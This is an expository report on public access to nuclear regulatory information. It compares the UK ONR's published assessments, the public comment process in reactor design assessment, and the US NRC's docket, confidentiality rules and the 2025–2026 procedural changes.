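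Some of the overdue work dates from the previous review, which ended in January 2015. ONR generally expects companies to finish such improvements within two years, so unless there was a good reason for the delay, the outstanding work was about eight years late. One item concerns the risk of flooding from the essential service water system. EDF told ONR that the remaining risk did not need an immediate response. The report gives only the title and reference number of the document in which EDF argued this, and it doesn't give the number of old shortfalls that remain.

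The limits are clearest in the engineering. One of the pumps that circulate water through the reactor has a bowl, or casing, with a repair dating from the start of its life. The inspector noted low fracture margins and a limited inspection regime, and told EDF to update the safety case, including its demonstration that failure of the bowl is incredible. The Central Electricity Generating Board made the same kind of argument about the pressure vessel in the 1980s. The report gives none of the figures a metallurgist would need to check EDF's argument: the stress on the bowl, the toughness of the metal and the size of any flaw that an inspection might miss.

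Flooding is similar. ONR wants EDF to use current data to estimate events with a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year, and to allow for climate change. Such an event has about a 0.3 per cent chance of happening in the 30 years to 2055, if the hazard does not grow. An outside expert could estimate the sea level in such a storm from public records, but would also need to know what level the station can withstand, which the report does not give.

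The reference list has 27 entries, including all 15 specialist assessments, but only one entry has a web address. A reader could request the others by number. The published report shows where EDF's review was weak and what ONR did about it, but a reader would need the safety case to find out whether the plant is safe.

### An unfinished safety case at Sizewell C

ONR publishes specialist reports more freely when it licenses a new station. For Hinkley Point C, it published *Reports related to decision to grant licence*, which includes 19 individual reports and a summary report on the developer's 2012 safety report. For Sizewell C, it released a dozen specialist reports from its 2020 to 2022 assessment, including one on security arrangements. After granting the licence in May 2024, it added the full project assessment report and five reassessments of matters that had changed or remained open.

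ONR's *Internal hazards proportionate reassessment of an application by Sizewell C Limited* (June 2024) assesses internal hazards, which are dangers that start on the site itself, such as fires, explosions and flying debris. The main one was that a turbine at Sizewell C might spin too fast, break up and throw heavy pieces of metal at Sizewell B next door. Several Sizewell B buildings, including the reactor building, stand in the zone where such pieces are most likely to land. ONR's inspector wrote that the layout did not meet ONR's initial expectations.

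According to the report, Sizewell C's early analysis assumed that each turbine would run out of control and break up about once in 100,000 years, and would break up closer to its normal speed 2.5 times as often. At those rates, one of the two turbines would break up about once in 14,000 years, though many of the pieces would presumably miss anything important. ONR's risk specialist said the early figures implied that Sizewell C's turbines would nearly double the expected frequency of a large radioactive release from Sizewell B. The company expected its new estimates to be much lower but had not formally given them to ONR.

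Sizewell C proposed to strengthen the turbine hall wall facing Sizewell B, and had studied steel plate up to 180 millimetres thick. The strength needed depends on the fragment the wall has to stop, and earlier safety cases assumed that the worst would be a third of a turbine disc. Sizewell C and the manufacturer, General Electric, argued that modern turbines were more likely to lose the end of the rotor shaft, which would hit with much less energy. ONR's structural specialist had so far found this credible, but the internal hazards inspector insisted that the company consider every credible fragment and not exclude the heavier disc fragment just because it was unlikely.

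When ONR wrote this, the company had not submitted a safety case for the turbine or the barrier. The inspectors relied on a strategy document, some supporting calculations, meetings and presentations. Three matters remained unresolved: the design of the barrier, the evidence for how often a turbine would run away, and the demonstration that the risk from all the fragments was as low as reasonably practicable. The inspector still recommended granting the licence, because ONR could stop the project at later hold points. The company expected to submit the safety case by the end of September 2025.

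That decision was defensible, because a site licence does not by itself permit anyone to run a turbine. Publication let people see that ONR had accepted a plan for dealing with the hazard before the company had shown that the plan would work. It came too late for anyone to use the reassessment to argue against the licence, but well before the turbines could endanger anyone. Critics could still press ONR on the barrier while the design was open to change.

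The same report shows redaction working reasonably well. ONR had asked the company to review the consequences of a hydrogen explosion, and the published text omits the location, some of the affected plant and where the hydrogen would be stored. Each gap is marked "[REDACTED]" without a reason, although security seems the most likely one. Readers can still learn that a hydrogen explosion at Sizewell C might damage Sizewell B's reserve cooling arrangements, and that ONR had not yet assessed the company's new study of the problem.

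By contrast, the project's full business case remains unpublished, so the public can examine ONR's doubts about the turbine in more detail than the government's reasons for funding the station.

### What faster regulation may change

In February 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a taskforce to speed up nuclear regulation. ONR had seen a draft of the announcement, which blamed differences between European regulators for delays and extra costs at Hinkley Point C. It told the government that the link between regulation and those delays "isn't true", but ministers kept the claim. The public learned of ONR's objection only through a freedom of information request, which The Ferret's *Starmer's claims about nuclear regulation 'not true'* reported in May.

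Faster regulation could reduce how much ONR publishes, even if nobody intends more secrecy. If ONR requires companies to seek formal permission less often, it will write fewer project assessment reports. In March 2025 it announced an "efficiency overhaul" at decommissioning sites. *Details of efficiency overhaul at decommissioning nuclear sites* (2025) records a reader's request to know exactly which requirements had been removed, which ONR answered by sending the project assessment report on the change. That report explains the withdrawal of the old requirements, but there may be no later reports in cases where those requirements would have led to further permission decisions. This may be sensible for low-risk work, but it makes it more important that ONR publishes its reasons for giving up a power.

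So far, the types of document that ONR offers the public seem much the same. In July 2026 its *Access to information* pages still listed project assessment reports, quarterly incident statements and the guides for inspectors. The openness policy is less settled. ONR wrote it to support its 2020 to 2025 strategy, and a new strategy followed in July 2026. ONR had scheduled a review of the policy for May.

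ONR is also revising its Safety Assessment Principles, the standards its inspectors use to judge submissions. The principles include the risk levels inspectors used for Sizewell B and Sizewell C. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* describes an eight-week public consultation on the revision, which closed on 18 September 2026, with the final version expected in December. Outsiders could comment on the standards that ONR will apply to every future safety case, which is more than they can usually do for a single decision. Anyone comparing the Sizewell C reports with later ones will need to check which edition the inspectors used.

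## Public comment on new reactor designs in Britain

Outsiders usually read ONR's reasons after it has decided, but they can comment on a new type of reactor while the regulators are still reviewing it. The review, called generic design assessment, is voluntary and comes before anyone has chosen a site. Ministers decide which designs enter, and the company that submits the design, called the requesting party, pays for the work. ONR examines safety and security. The Environment Agency, which regulates pollution and radioactive waste in England, examines environmental effects, and Natural Resources Wales joins in if the company may want to build there. The Environment Agency's *New nuclear power stations* describes up to three steps, which together take around four years. The regulators first agree what the review will cover, then look for fundamental flaws, and finally assess the design in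 detail. A design that passes all three steps receives separate acceptances from ONR and the environmental regulator. Neither acceptance lets anyone build, but a developer with both can expect fewer surprises when it applies for a site licence and environmental permits.

### One comment, one reply

The public can comment from the start of the second step of the assessment. Under rules that ONR and the environmental regulators published in 2023, the company sets up a website with its safety, security and environmental submissions and explanations for non-specialists. Anyone may comment through the site or by post. The company gives each comment a reference number, aims to answer within 30 calendar days, and sends copies of the comment and its answer to an office that the regulators run jointly. The regulators read both and use them if they think them relevant. People who want to stay anonymous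 can write to the joint office, which forwards their comments without their names. The comment process closes about four months before the assessment ends.

The company, not the regulator, first decides what to remove from its submissions as confidential. If a comment concerns withheld material, the company should answer as fully as it can and explain the gap in its answer. The rules provide no appeal against a removal. The regulators have the full text and could presumably object if the company removed too much, but outsiders would not know whether they had. The duty to publish is also a little uncertain. Under the 2023 rules, the company "shall" publish its submissions, but the Office for Nuclear Regulation says on its website only that companies are "encouraged" to publish detailed design information.

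Under the same rules, the process "is not intended to encourage a continuing debate". The company has to answer the comment as written, and anyone who wants to follow it up must submit a new one. UK HPR1000's *Common comment themes*, a summary by the Chinese and French companies behind that reactor, includes a question about why the design had no core catcher, a structure that holds and cools molten fuel if it melts through the reactor vessel. The companies replied that the reactor did not need one because operators could flood the space around the vessel to keep the molten fuel inside, and they referred the reader to a chapter of the safety report. A barrister at the Sizewell B inquiry could have asked straight away how certain they were that the water would cool the vessel fast enough, whereas a commenter under the 2023 rules might wait another month for the answer.

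Some of the companies' replies contained very little detail for a critic to assess. When people asked about the quality of components, the companies answered that "multiple aspects of the design and quality management arrangements" would ensure it. Individual commenters may have received more detail than the summary contains.

### Two hundred comments on five designs

The Environment Agency has published counts of public comments for most of the recent designs, in summaries such as *GDA Step 2 of the GE Vernova Hitachi SMR* (2025) and *GDA Step 2 of the Holtec International SMR-300* (2026). An SMR is a small modular reactor, designed to be built largely from factory-made sections. The figures for Hitachi-GE's UK ABWR, a boiling water reactor, come from Icarus Collective's *Evaluation of the consultation and engagement on the Generic Design Assessment* (2018).

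| Design | Comments to the company | Period counted | Comments a month | Responses to the formal consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK ABWR | 83 | January 2014 to August 2017 | 1.9 | 35 |
| UK HPR1000 | 73 | November 2017 to September 2021 | 1.6 | 52 |
| Rolls-Royce SMR | 36 | April 2023 to April 2024 | 2.8 | Consultation due in February 2027 |
| BWRX-300 (GE Vernova Hitachi) | 7 | December 2024 to August 2025 | 0.8 | No consultation |
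| SMR-300 (Holtec) | 9 | August 2024 to November 2025 | 0.6 | No consultation |

The first two designs to go through the process were the EPR, now under construction at Hinkley Point and Sizewell, and Westinghouse's AP1000. According to the Environment Agency's overview of past assessments, EDF and Areva put the EPR submission online and invited comments in 2007, and the agency consulted on both designs from June to October 2010. The overview does not give the number of comments received.

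The formal consultation is separate from the comments process. The Environment Agency, with Natural Resources Wales if the design might be built in Wales, publishes its preliminary findings during the third step and invites responses for about 12 weeks. It then answers the points itself, so respondents hear from a regulator and not only from the company. ONR holds no such consultation. The agency consults only if the review is thorough enough to end in an acceptance. Neither GE Vernova Hitachi nor Holtec asked for a third step, so the public's only formal contributions on those two designs were the seven and nine comments.

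*Enabling nuclear regulation for a net zero future* (McGoff, 2022) reported that during the UK HPR1000 assessment the regulators sent the company 1,774 queries, about 24 for each public comment. They also raised 60 "regulatory observations", each setting out a potential concern that the company had to resolve. The company sent the regulators more than 2,600 submissions.

Many comments had little to do with engineering. Two of the seven on the BWRX-300 were offers to help the company, and others asked for the names of its staff or asked about making hydrogen. The Environment Agency described the 36 comments on the Rolls-Royce design as mainly supportive, and they covered topics such as district heating and British jobs.

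### What the 2018 evaluation found

The Environment Agency commissioned Icarus Collective in March 2014 to evaluate its public engagement on the UK ABWR. The evaluators had about 22 days for the work, spread over three and a half years. They watched a national workshop in Birmingham, read feedback forms, and interviewed in depth 12 people from the three regulators and eight who had attended events.

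Icarus concluded that public engagement had been valuable, but more for showing openness and building relationships and trust than for informing the assessments. Commenting usefully on a reactor design took time and considerable technical expertise, and few outsiders had the knowledge or could pay for an expert assessment. One campaigner told the evaluators that charities had become poorer since the 2008 recession and that "real technical scrutiny from outside government is very difficult". Few campaign groups came to the national workshop, for which the organisers had decided not to pay travel expenses.

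The finding about expertise is more convincing than the one about trust, which was supported mostly by the regulators' own staff. Some people who attended the events in Thornbury, near a proposed site at Oldbury, praised the staff's explanations, but one called the whole consultation "window dressing". The regulators had invited Hitachi-GE to answer technical questions, and some visitors concluded that the company and the regulators were working together.

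The evaluators also finished too early to measure how the responses influenced the assessments. Although the report is dated June 2018, it describes the final decision, due in December 2017, as still to come. Icarus therefore did not compare the assessments before and after the consultation, and instead recorded that assessors did not expect the responses to change much.

The evaluation focused on the Environment Agency's work, so it provides limited evidence about reactor safety. Visitors to the events often wanted to discuss accidents, a subject ONR is responsible for. ONR's staff attended some events, but one participant thought it looked strange that ONR did not consult the public. The evaluation does not show whether a consultation by ONR would have told its specialists anything useful.

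Between November 2014 and September 2015, the Environment Agency ran a dialogue with a sample of the public. Sciencewise, a British programme that supports public discussion of science policy, partly funded it. The agency asked participants how they wanted to be involved, what they needed to know, and what would give them more confidence in the regulators' decisions. Afterwards the regulators promised to concentrate on people living within 25 miles of proposed sites. They also agreed to consider using more diagrams and social media, to explain how design assessment fitted in with other approvals, and to keep meeting people face to face.

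Icarus, which had also evaluated the dialogue, found that they had mostly kept these commitments, although publicity on Anglesey relied too heavily on social media for an elderly population. But the commitments were about reaching people and explaining things to them. None that Icarus lists would have helped a local group hire an engineer, as objectors to Sizewell B had wanted to do with public money in 1982.

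### Did any comment change an assessment?

A member of the Environment Agency's staff told Icarus that consultation responses had led to changes on "only a few occasions", but thought this was still good value. Icarus does not describe any of these occasions, so readers cannot tell whether the agency changed a technical conclusion or reworded a paragraph.

The Environment Agency published its conclusions on the UK HPR1000 before and after consulting the public, which allows a rough check of the consultation's effect. *Assessing new nuclear power station designs* (2021) lists six potential issues that would need resolving before construction and 45 lesser "assessment findings" for a future operator to deal with. The 52 responses raised over 200 points, and many respondents commented on specific technical matters in the agency's reports. The final decision again had 45 findings, but the agency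 had closed all six issues because the company had supplied more information.

The unchanged total suggests that nobody outside the agency had found a serious problem it had missed, or at least that nobody had persuaded it of one. The consultation may still have been useful, since a response could have improved the wording of a finding without changing the total. The agency answered respondents' points in an appendix to its 197-page decision document and explained why it disagreed with them.

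For the three small reactors, the Environment Agency reported that no comment had directly affected its assessment, though at least one was technically sound. In the BWRX-300, water circulates through the core without a pump, largely because hot water rises and cooler water sinks. A commenter pointed out that this natural circulation does not drive all of the flow at some stages of operation, and the company acknowledged the point. The regulators presumably knew this already. The public's most practical contribution to that assessment may have been one that required no knowledge of reactors. A commenter noticed that documents were missing from the website at the start of the second step. The agency also recorded a delay in uploading documents, but not whether the comment had prompted the company to correct it.

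### Why the comments had so little effect

Weak publicity explains some of the low numbers. The agency noted that GE Vernova Hitachi and Holtec had both done little to promote the process, and their designs drew fewer than one comment a month. Rolls-Royce SMR, which used press releases, social media and industry events, drew nearly three. Rolls-Royce is also a famous British name, so publicity may not explain the whole difference. None of the 36 comments on its design affected the assessment either. The UK ABWR consultation drew only 35 responses, despite newspaper advertisements, posters in libraries and a developer's newsletter delivered to about 16,000 homes.

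The limited scope of the reviews was a bigger obstacle to public comment. People living near Oldbury and on Anglesey wanted to talk about traffic, house prices and whether Britain needed nuclear power, which a generic review does not cover. Some local people may have been saving their comments for a decision about the site. The way the regulators divided their work made the problem worse. The consultation on the UK HPR1000 excluded the safety and security of the design, so anyone worried about a meltdown had to write to the company. It was easier to get a written answer from a regulator about waste water than about the reactor vessel.

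Even the material within the consultation's scope was very hard to get through. About 300 of the 2,600 submissions on the UK HPR1000 concerned the environment. A volunteer with access to all 300 who read one a day would have needed ten months, but the consultation lasted 12 weeks. The agency condensed the material into a consultation document, eight assessment reports and a plain English summary. Participants in the earlier UK ABWR consultation had found a similar summary helpful, but a summary is more useful for learning about a design than for finding mistakes in it.

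The effect of redaction on public comment is harder to test. Icarus gives several reasons why people did not respond, including lack of resources and a belief that responding was pointless, but missing information is not among them. Most commenters asked general questions that the published text could answer. A missing figure may have mattered a great deal to the few who could have checked a calculation, as in the invented case of the cooling pumps. Redaction probably matters more for safety submissions than for environmental ones, because safety submissions contain more security-sensitive detail and more supplier data.

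The regulators attribute the low yield of public comments partly to the soundness of their own review. Assessors told Icarus that they had worked thoroughly over a long period and were confident in their conclusions. They raised 1,774 queries on a single design, so they may well have found most of what an outsider would. But the low yield is weak evidence of this, because hardly any of the comments seriously tested the review. If ten independent reactor engineers had read the full submissions and found nothing, that would be much stronger evidence.

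The Environment Agency consults after it has reached preliminary conclusions, so respondents have to persuade specialists that they were wrong. Some assessors told Icarus that consulting earlier might help them more. Cottrell's early doubts about the Sizewell B pressure vessel support this view, although few people who comment on a design have his expertise.

The lack of outside expertise and the narrow scope seem to explain the results better than redaction or publicity does. If so, publishing more of the submissions would not by itself improve the comments much.

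### Who uses the assessments afterwards

The published assessments may be more useful to the nuclear industry than to the public. If a developer applies to build a reviewed design, the regulators expect its application to start from the generic submissions. The Environment Agency's *Assessing new nuclear power station designs* (2022) explains that the agency would then concentrate on the site and the operator, including the operator's plans for dealing with the 45 findings. Because the findings are public, a local group could use them years later to question a developer about unfinished work. The company must also keep its submissions online for as long as the acceptances remain valid, currently ten years.

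So far, only one of the four designs that completed all three steps, the EPR, is under construction in Britain. There is some evidence that later applicants learned from its review. The companies behind the UK HPR1000 reported using experience from the EPR assessment when they designed their procedures for controlling design changes. But EDF, a partner in both projects, had taken part in the earlier assessment, so it did not need published reports to find out what had gone wrong.

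Regulators in other countries could use the British reports in a similar way. Rolls-Royce SMR has a contract in the Czech Republic, and a Swedish developer has also selected the company (Pynn, 2026, *Regulating modular nuclear reactors*), so regulators in both countries have an obvious reason to read the reports. There is clearer evidence of British regulators using foreign work. In May 2026 they announced that they would draw on overseas reviews and might assess some topics jointly with other regulators, while still making decisions under British rules. Regulators that cooperate this closely can probably share confidential material directly, so publication matters less to them than to outside engineers, who depend on it.

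British regulators are trying to complete design assessments within two years and plan to issue updated guidance by spring 2027, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Improving design assessment for new nuclear power stations*. This might leave the public little time to comment. The BWRX-300's two-step review took just under two years, but people had less than nine months to comment because the first step took almost 11 months and the comments process closed more than three months before the end of the review. For the UK ABWR, they had three and a half years.

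The next substantial test of public comment will be the Environment Agency's consultation on the Rolls-Royce design, which the agency originally planned for January 2026 and now expects to open in February 2027. By then Rolls-Royce will already have a contract to supply the first reactors, on Anglesey, so local people will have that site in mind when they read the agency's findings, which are for a generic site.

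## The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public docket

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil reactors in the United States, keeps a public file, called a docket, for each application. Outsiders can read much of the correspondence between the company and the regulator while the review is still going on. Anyone can search the docket through the NRC's online library, ADAMS, or make an appointment to examine documents and order copies at its public reading room. In Britain, people who comment on a reactor design see what the company has posted, and later whatever the regulators release.

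The docket begins with the company's application. Its main safety document, the safety analysis report, does much the same job as a British safety case. NRC staff then send the company numbered requests for additional information, which go into the docket along with the company's replies. At the end, the staff write a safety evaluation, which corresponds to ONR's assessment reports and explains topic by topic why they accept the design. In the invented case of the standby pumps, an American reader could have seen the inspector's question about the older model and the company's answer about the faulty relay before the decision. ONR would probably have listed both letters only by title, if at all.

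The docket is incomplete even before redaction. NRC staff sometimes audit a company's calculations in the company's own electronic reading room without taking copies, so the docket contains a summary of the audit but not the calculations.

The docket also holds letters from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of up to 15 specialists, many with careers in universities, national laboratories or the industry. Congress created it to advise the commission independently on the hazards of reactors and on proposed safety standards. Members can read the confidential versions of documents. They question the company and the NRC's staff, usually at meetings open to the public, and then report to the commission in a public letter. The committee has both the knowledge and the documents to test the regulators' work, a combination that hardly anyone who commented on the British designs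 had.

### How a company gets a passage withheld

Section 2.390 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 2.390) governs what the NRC may withhold. *Public inspections, exemptions, requests for withholding*, in the government's online edition of the code (eCFR), gives the text as it stood in July 2026. The NRC must make its final records public, expressly including letters to and from companies about a licence, unless it finds a compelling reason not to or the material falls into one of nine categories. Most of these categories match exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, and one covers trade secrets and other proprietary information.

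Suppose a pump maker wants to keep its table of test starts out of the docket. The plant operator must request this when it files the table, and must mark each page containing the information with a word such as "proprietary". It must also state the ground for withholding beside the passage, or at the top of the page if the ground covers the whole page. In practice, companies put brackets round the confidential words and file a second version for the public with the brackets empty. NRC staff have no duty to look for secrets in unmarked documents and may post them, so a company that forgets to mark a page can have its confidential information made public.

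The pump maker must then sign a sworn statement, called an affidavit, because it owns the information that the operator files. The signatory must be an officer or senior manager whom the company has specifically authorised to review the material. The affidavit identifies the passages to be withheld and gives the reasons, and in the July 2026 text it also had to state the harm that disclosure would cause. It normally goes into the docket, so readers can see a named person's reasons, whereas ONR gave no reason for the hydrogen passages it cut from its Sizewell C report.

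NRC staff then decide whether the material is confidential. They consider whether the maker has kept it in confidence, whether businesses customarily do the same with such material, whether the NRC received it in confidence, and whether it is available in public sources. A table that the maker shows only to customers under contract would probably qualify as confidential.

Even then, the NRC must weigh the owner's "demonstrated concern for protection of a competitive position" (as worded in the July 2026 text) against the public's right to be "fully apprised as to the bases for and effects of" the decision. The NRC can therefore agree that a table is confidential and publish it anyway. Westinghouse, the company behind Sizewell B's design, challenged an earlier version of this rule in the 1970s, and a federal appeals court upheld the rule. In the pump case, a sensible compromise would be to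 withhold the table but disclose that the model on order had failed at twice the claimed rate.

If the NRC refuses a company's request to withhold a document, it gives the company its reasons and a date on which it will release the document. The company can sometimes prevent the release by withdrawing the document, but not once the document has, for example, formed part of the basis for a decision, gone to the advisory committee, or become the subject of a freedom of information request.

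On paper, the NRC's process is stricter than Britain's design assessment, where the company makes the first redactions and outsiders cannot appeal. Its weakness is that the company still chooses what to bracket as confidential. The company knows exactly what each bracket hides and has a commercial reason to defend it, while the official checking the request may have hundreds of pages to review and little reason to dispute a single number.

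### Reading withheld material under a protective order

Under 10 CFR 2.390, the commission can let parties to a licensing hearing inspect proprietary material withheld from the public, under a protective order that forbids them to pass it on. The judges can hear evidence about the material in a closed session. If the NRC later decides that the information should be public, it must also release the transcript of that session.

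To become a party, a group must show standing, often by having members who live near the plant. It also needs at least one admissible "contention", a specific claim that something is wrong with the application, supported by facts or expert opinion. But the group may need the missing figures to write the contention that would entitle it to see them. To address this, the NRC includes an order in many hearing notices that lets potential parties request access early, generally within 10 days. They must show that they are likely to have standing and explain why the public version isn't enough.

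An engineer who read the pump maker's table in this way could tell the judges that the model on order had failed twice in 1,000 starts, but could not tell a newspaper or ask a colleague at another plant whether the new relay also fails. The arrangement helps critics who already know what to look for and can pay for a lawyer, but not readers who might have recognised the problem by chance.

### Boron in the NuScale reactor

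NuScale, an Oregon company, applied at the end of 2016 for certification of a small reactor that would cool itself after an accident without pumps or outside power. Valves would release steam from the reactor vessel into a steel containment vessel around it. The steam would condense on the cold wall, and the water would flow back to the core.

NuScale analysed this process in a report, *Long-Term Cooling Methodology*, and filed it in a proprietary version, whose number ends in P, and a public version, whose number ends in NP. In the public version, curly brackets enclose blank spaces, and a code beside each refers to a paragraph of the affidavit. In its affidavits, NuScale typically stated that it had spent a considerable sum developing its methods and that the information's value was substantial but hard to quantify. A reader of the public version could follow how the cooling was supposed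 to work but could not repeat all of the calculations.

The water in the reactor contains dissolved boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps control the chain reaction. When the water boils, most of the boron stays behind, so the steam condenses into water containing very little boron. This water could collect in the downcomer, the space through which water flows down to the bottom of the core. If a large amount then entered the core at once, it might restart the chain reaction after the reactor had shut down.

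In March 2020, more than three years into the review, the advisory committee warned publicly that this could happen. NuScale changed the design, adding holes in the riser, the chimney above the core, so that water containing boron would mix with the water in the downcomer. In July the committee recommended that the NRC approve the design but was still concerned that operators trying to recover from an accident might push water without boron into the core. The staff finished their safety evaluation in August 2020, and the NRC certified the design in January 2023.

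The committee deserves much of the credit, but NRC staff had asked NuScale earlier how boron would move during long periods of cooling, and NuScale's engineers worked out the solution. The public didn't find the problem. No outside parties read the proprietary version under a protective order, because the NRC certifies designs through rulemaking, without a contested licensing hearing.

Publishing the committee's letters and transcripts also allowed journalists and critics of the design to report the problem before the staff had finished its review. It put the unresolved concern about operators on record for anyone who later reviewed a plant of this type. NuScale's larger reactor, which the NRC approved in 2025, carries extra boron inside the containment that dissolves into the returning water. The company would have known about the problem without a public letter, but the letter made it harder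 for the NRC or a future customer to forget it.

A careful reader of the public version might have raised the question, since it depends on the fact that boiling leaves dissolved substances behind. But the reader would have needed the concentrations and flow rates to tell whether the problem was serious. The committee had those figures and time to study them. This case supports giving independent specialists full access and publishing their conclusions more than it supports publishing every calculation.

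### Documents withdrawn after September 2001

In October 2001, a month after the September 11 attacks, the NRC took its whole website offline. It restored the site in stages after staff had checked for material that might help an attacker. In October 2004, after journalists found sensitive documents still online, it closed the public part of ADAMS, its online document library. It reopened the library gradually over the following months but withheld some documents, including detailed reactor engineering information that had previously been public.

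The NRC also stopped publishing the results of its security inspections in 2004. In 2006 it resumed releasing the covering letters, which showed in general terms whether inspectors had found anything but left out the details, which could have helped someone exploit a security problem.

Some of this withholding works through the rule on commercial secrets. 10 CFR 2.390 treats correspondence about a plant's physical protection as commercial or financial information, although security is a better reason than competition for withholding a plan of the guard posts. But the 2004 closure of the library also cut off ordinary safety correspondence while staff screened it, including for people preparing hearing requests. A regulator can avoid such a closure by screening documents as they arrive.

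### Dropping the test of competitive harm

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. Several of the resulting rules affect what outsiders can read or challenge.

| Change | Published | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive harm removed from the test for confidentiality | 26 November 2025 | In force |
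| New freedom of information procedures | 6 March 2026 | In force |
| Environmental findings removed from mandatory hearings | 15 April 2026 | In force since 15 May |
| Statement of harm removed from affidavits | 11 August 2026 | Due to take effect on 26 October unless significant adverse comments stopped it |
| Faster contested hearings | 3 November 2026 | In force since 3 December for hearings announced from that date |
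| Narrower role for the advisory committee | Announced 12 November 2026 | Not in force before late January 2027 |

The November 2025 change removed a fifth consideration from the test for confidentiality. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025), staff used to consider whether disclosure was likely to cause substantial harm to the owner's competitive position. They took into account the information's value, its development cost, and how easily others could obtain or duplicate it. For the pump table, staff could have asked whether a rival could learn much the same by testing a few pumps.

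The NRC's reason was the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual shops received in food stamps. Lower courts had long held that the government could withhold commercial information of this kind only if its release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court found no such requirement in the Freedom of Information Act. It ruled that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Justice Breyer, dissenting in part, would have required some genuine harm to the owner.

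The NRC did not ask for public comment on the changes because it considered them procedural, with no effect on the substantive rights of outside parties (NRC, 2025). That is debatable, since a test of what counts as confidential helps determine what outsiders can read. A comment period might also have caught a small mistake in the explanation of the change, which cites section 2.309, on hearing requests, instead of 2.390. The code itself shows the deletion in the right place.

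For at least 11 months after the change, companies still had to swear to the harm that disclosure would cause. The August 2026 rule was meant to end this by removing the statement of harm from the affidavit. Under the rule, the final balance also refers to protecting "the identified information" instead of a competitive position. The NRC described the rule as non-controversial and said it kept the longstanding balance between openness and protecting sensitive information. NRC (2026) gave the public until 10 September to object.

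If harm no longer decides whether information is confidential, requiring every company to describe it may seem unnecessary. NuScale's affidavits suggest that the descriptions were often too general to be much use anyway. But the NRC has kept the second part of the test, which weighs the public's right to know against a "demonstrated concern" for protecting the information. None of the four remaining considerations measures harm, so it is unclear what a company would now demonstrate. For example, a pump maker could show that it customarily kept its failures secret, but that would give the official little to weigh against a neighbour's interest in reading about them.

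*Argus Leader* did not oblige the NRC to go this far. The court was interpreting an exemption in the information law, while the NRC's final balance comes from its own regulation. Congress had also amended the law in 2016, after the newspaper made its request, so that an agency may generally withhold exempt material only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. Courts have disagreed about what this requires for commercial information. If someone requests a redacted passage, the NRC may still have to ask the company about harm, possibly years after the company filed the document. British and European exemptions for commercial information still generally depend on likely harm.

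The NRC published the August rule at a bad time for anyone who wanted to object. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) shows that five other proposals were open for comment that day, covering environmental reviews, radiation protection, reactor licensing, transport packages and low-level waste. A small group with one lawyer would probably have worked on at least one of these before the wording of an affidavit.

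Another part of the same rule makes this sort of thing more likely to go unnoticed. Since 1985 the NRC had required itself to invite comments after adopting certain rules without consulting anyone first, to give people "a chance to expose any errors or oversights". The August rule makes these invitations optional. The NRC argues that federal law doesn't require them and that it normally consults beforehand on policy statements and interpretations of its rules.

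The March 2026 rule on information requests is less contentious. The NRC's *Freedom of Information Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) began as a staff recommendation that the commission approved in April 2024, a year before the executive order. According to the NRC, the rule follows a Justice Department template and gives more specific duties to the official who helps requesters with delays and disputes. In the department's template, a company's confidentiality marking expires after 10 years unless the company justifies a longer period. A similar limit on the licensing docket would matter because a reactor may run for 60 years and a supplier's data can lose its commercial value long before then.

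### Hearings that begin before the staff finish

The Atomic Energy Act requires a hearing before the NRC grants certain licences, such as a permit to build a power reactor, even if nobody objects. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) explains that the Act does not prescribe the format or purpose of these mandatory hearings. The commissioners used to hold them at the end of the staff's review, to check whether it was adequate. They sent the staff written questions beforehand, and the answers went into the docket.

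A new policy shifts the emphasis to early public participation. In a related rule, NRC (2026) removed a requirement that officials presiding over hearings make specific environmental findings. The commission had concluded that the Act did not require detailed findings at a mandatory hearing.

An early session should help local people who want to change a project, because the company has not yet settled everything. But the staff will not have written their evaluation by then, so the commissioners cannot question them about it in public, and the docket will probably lack a record of what the commissioners thought of the finished review.

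Contested hearings, which take place when an outsider's contention is admitted, have changed more. The NRC proposed *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* in March 2026 and allowed 30 days for comments. Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings*, an investor newsletter, reports that the NRC expects the final rule to save $67.4 million from 2026 to 2030, including $33.1 million for applicants.

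The NRC expects hearing requests in 15 proceedings a year, and expects about five of those proceedings to reach the stage at which judges hear evidence. The old model schedule allowed about nine months for that stage, but on average it took substantially longer. It should now take three and a half to four and a half months. In the most complex cases, the judges have 135 days to decide the contentions and can extend the deadline only in extraordinary circumstances.

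The NRC wants to speed up hearings partly because it has less time to decide on new reactors. Pillsbury, a law firm that commented on the proposal, notes that the NRC now has 18 months for each decision, compared with 25 under a 2024 Act of Congress. Orrick, another law firm, says in *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) that hearings have sometimes involved long litigation over issues with little bearing on safety. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the final rule "preserves public participation while making the hearing process more efficient", according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).

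Most of the time saved comes from starting hearings earlier. The judges will generally begin hearing a contention as soon as they admit it, without waiting for the staff to complete their technical review, though they can wait if the staff are not yet able to take a position. Objectors may therefore have to attack the company's case before the regulator has given its verdict, as they did at Sizewell B. As at Sizewell, the regulator's staff could still act on any real problem the hearings revealed.

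The shorter deadlines for requesting a hearing at the start of a review are harder to defend. Outsiders still have 60 days in the most complex cases, but they have 45 for most licence renewals and amendments and 30 for some increases in a reactor's power. NuScale's application ran to almost 12,000 pages, so a group with 60 days would have to read about 200 pages a day, all before seeing any of the staff's questions.

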